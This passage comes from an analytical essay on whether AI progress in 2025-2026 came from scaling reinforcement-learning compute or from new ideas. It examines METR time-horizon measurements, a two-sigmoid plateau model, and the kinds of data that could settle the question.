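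However, METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out catch-up scaling, because total training compute can grow steadily while RL takes a rising share of it. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better by comparison.

The public can't resolve these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models make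 that position untenable.

### Time horizons became harder to measure

METR mainly reports time horizons at a 50% success rate. GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes in its January 2026 figures. By May, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

This looks like a steep acceleration, but METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Most of the tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but not how long. A slowdown or a further acceleration would then be hard to see.

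METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

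This difference is consistent with RL being important, but it does little to show whether the gains came from new ideas or from scaling, because better RL methods and more RL compute should both help most on checkable tasks.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark gives a misleading impression of real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. But success rates below 80% still improved substantially. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so neither trend measures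 the models alone.

### A model in which reasoning gains level off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, offered a mathematical case for a slowdown. They used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and treated capability as the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

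B is the capability of the base model and R is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each part. Both B and R are sigmoid functions of the release date, t. These S-shaped curves grow almost exponentially at first, pass an inflection point halfway to their ceiling, and then level off.

Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning training works only on a strong base model. They prove that a product of sigmoids, each with a later inflection point than the last, can grow roughly exponentially until the final sigmoid levels off, so a steady trend can come from a succession of separate technologies. Greenblatt also attributes the trend to separate advances, but he expects new ones to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues don't assume this, so their model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough.

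The fitted base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after o1-preview came out. The reasoning curve was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The table shows how well several curves matched the measured horizons. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error that Ge and colleagues report.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
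|---|---|---|
| Base and reasoning both sigmoid | 204 | 14 |
| Base and reasoning both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |
| METR's single exponential | 340 | 18 |
| A single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |

These errors are weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it, and the two-sigmoid model has six parameters for its curves, while METR's exponential has two. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, but the comparison measures errors in minutes, which gives most weight to the few AI models with the longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

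A more serious problem is that the newest model in the data came out more than six months before the reasoning curve's estimated inflection point. Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the data contain little information about when the curve will bend. Cheng and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their RL training curves.

Later results have contradicted the single sigmoid, which had the smallest error. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one reached on 6 June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January figures, so the ceiling should be below about seven hours. But Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Although METR had changed some of its tasks in the meantime, that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

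The two-sigmoid model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so only results from the second half of 2026 are evidence about the predicted plateau. The November reports of continued exponential growth count against the model, as does Fable 5.2's score. But less than five months had passed, and the model allows some further growth. Its reasoning part was only halfway to its ceiling in June, so it could still nearly double the horizon, and any remaining growth in the base part would add to that. A reliable measurement showing that horizons had grown severalfold since June would be strong evidence against the model.

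Even a clear plateau would not show why the gains had stopped. The reasoning curve depends only on a model's release date, so it cannot separate the effects of RL compute, methods, environments and anything else that changed over time.

### Why continued progress doesn't refute the scaling reading

Total compute kept growing while RL caught up, so RL compute could grow with it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold, but companies still had much more compute in 2026 than in 2025.

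Pretraining may have improved as well. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A better base model could raise final scores even if the developer used no more RL.

Environments may also have offset slower growth in compute. If companies overcame the shortage of environments that Greenblatt described in May 2025, each unit of RL compute may have brought a larger gain in 2026 than in 2025. Such progress would not necessarily support the view that new ideas drove the gains, since environments can resemble either research or capital.

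Longer answers could also have kept scores rising. Ord expected developers to rely more on them once RL became expensive, so rising benchmark scores alone don't contradict his forecast. Testing it requires knowing whether models still improved at a fixed answer length. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison, described above, suggests that longer answers were not the whole explanation, at least up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

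By 2026, AI systems were also helping with the research. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. According to iXBT's article, OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but agents that run experiments and write code let researchers test more ideas. If METR is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, extra research effort may have made up for a declining gain from RL scaling. Progress would then have sped up because more research was done, not necessarily because each unit of research yielded more.

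It is also possible that RL compute had not finished catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed what share of their compute goes to RL, or when that share stopped rising, if it has. The dates in the forecasts assume a pace of growth that no company has confirmed. If training environments were scarce in 2025, some of the easy scaling may have been delayed until 2026, and it would be too early to tell whether progress slows once RL catches up.

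### Why a slowdown would not prove it

A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret. Progress could slow even if the earlier gains came from new ideas, because researchers might not have another idea ready when the gains from reasoning training run out. A shortage of good environments or pretraining data could also slow progress, whatever caused the earlier gains.

Companies might slow down on purpose. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Companies can also keep their best models for internal use. Outsiders would then see slower progress even if those models were improving as quickly as before.

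An apparent slowdown could also come from how progress is measured. METR's original tasks were too short for the best models of 2026, and a score can't rise much once a model solves nearly everything in a test. The choice of scale also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's method as anchoring capability in human working time. METR's chart is logarithmic, so an increase from one hour to two counts as the same step as an increase from ten hours to twenty, even though they need not be equally difficult for a developer to achieve.

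### What would distinguish the two readings

The clearest test would compare several generations of models with the same total training compute and the same known RL share. Suppose a developer trains two models a year apart, each with 10²⁶ FLOP and half of that on RL, and tests them with the same limit on answer length. An improvement in the second model could not come from catch-up scaling or growth in total compute. If such models kept improving about as fast as they did in 2025, the developer could sustain that pace without increasing compute. If they barely improved, the earlier gains probably depended heavily on scaling.

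The developer would also have to report how much it spent on environments and how much its researchers used AI. Otherwise, an improvement at constant compute might come from buying more tasks or doing much more research, and we still couldn't tell how productive each unit of research was.

Companies are unlikely to hold total compute constant for an experiment, but they could publish enough data for others to adjust for its growth. Outsiders would need each model's pretraining and RL FLOP, reported separately, and its scores at several answer lengths. If RL's share of compute had stopped rising and progress continued after adjusting for growth in total compute, the continued gains could not be due to catch-up scaling.

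Anthropic already has much of this information. The data that METR received included measures of pretraining, RL and the training compute for each area, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding the causes of the acceleration, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could help others move faster.
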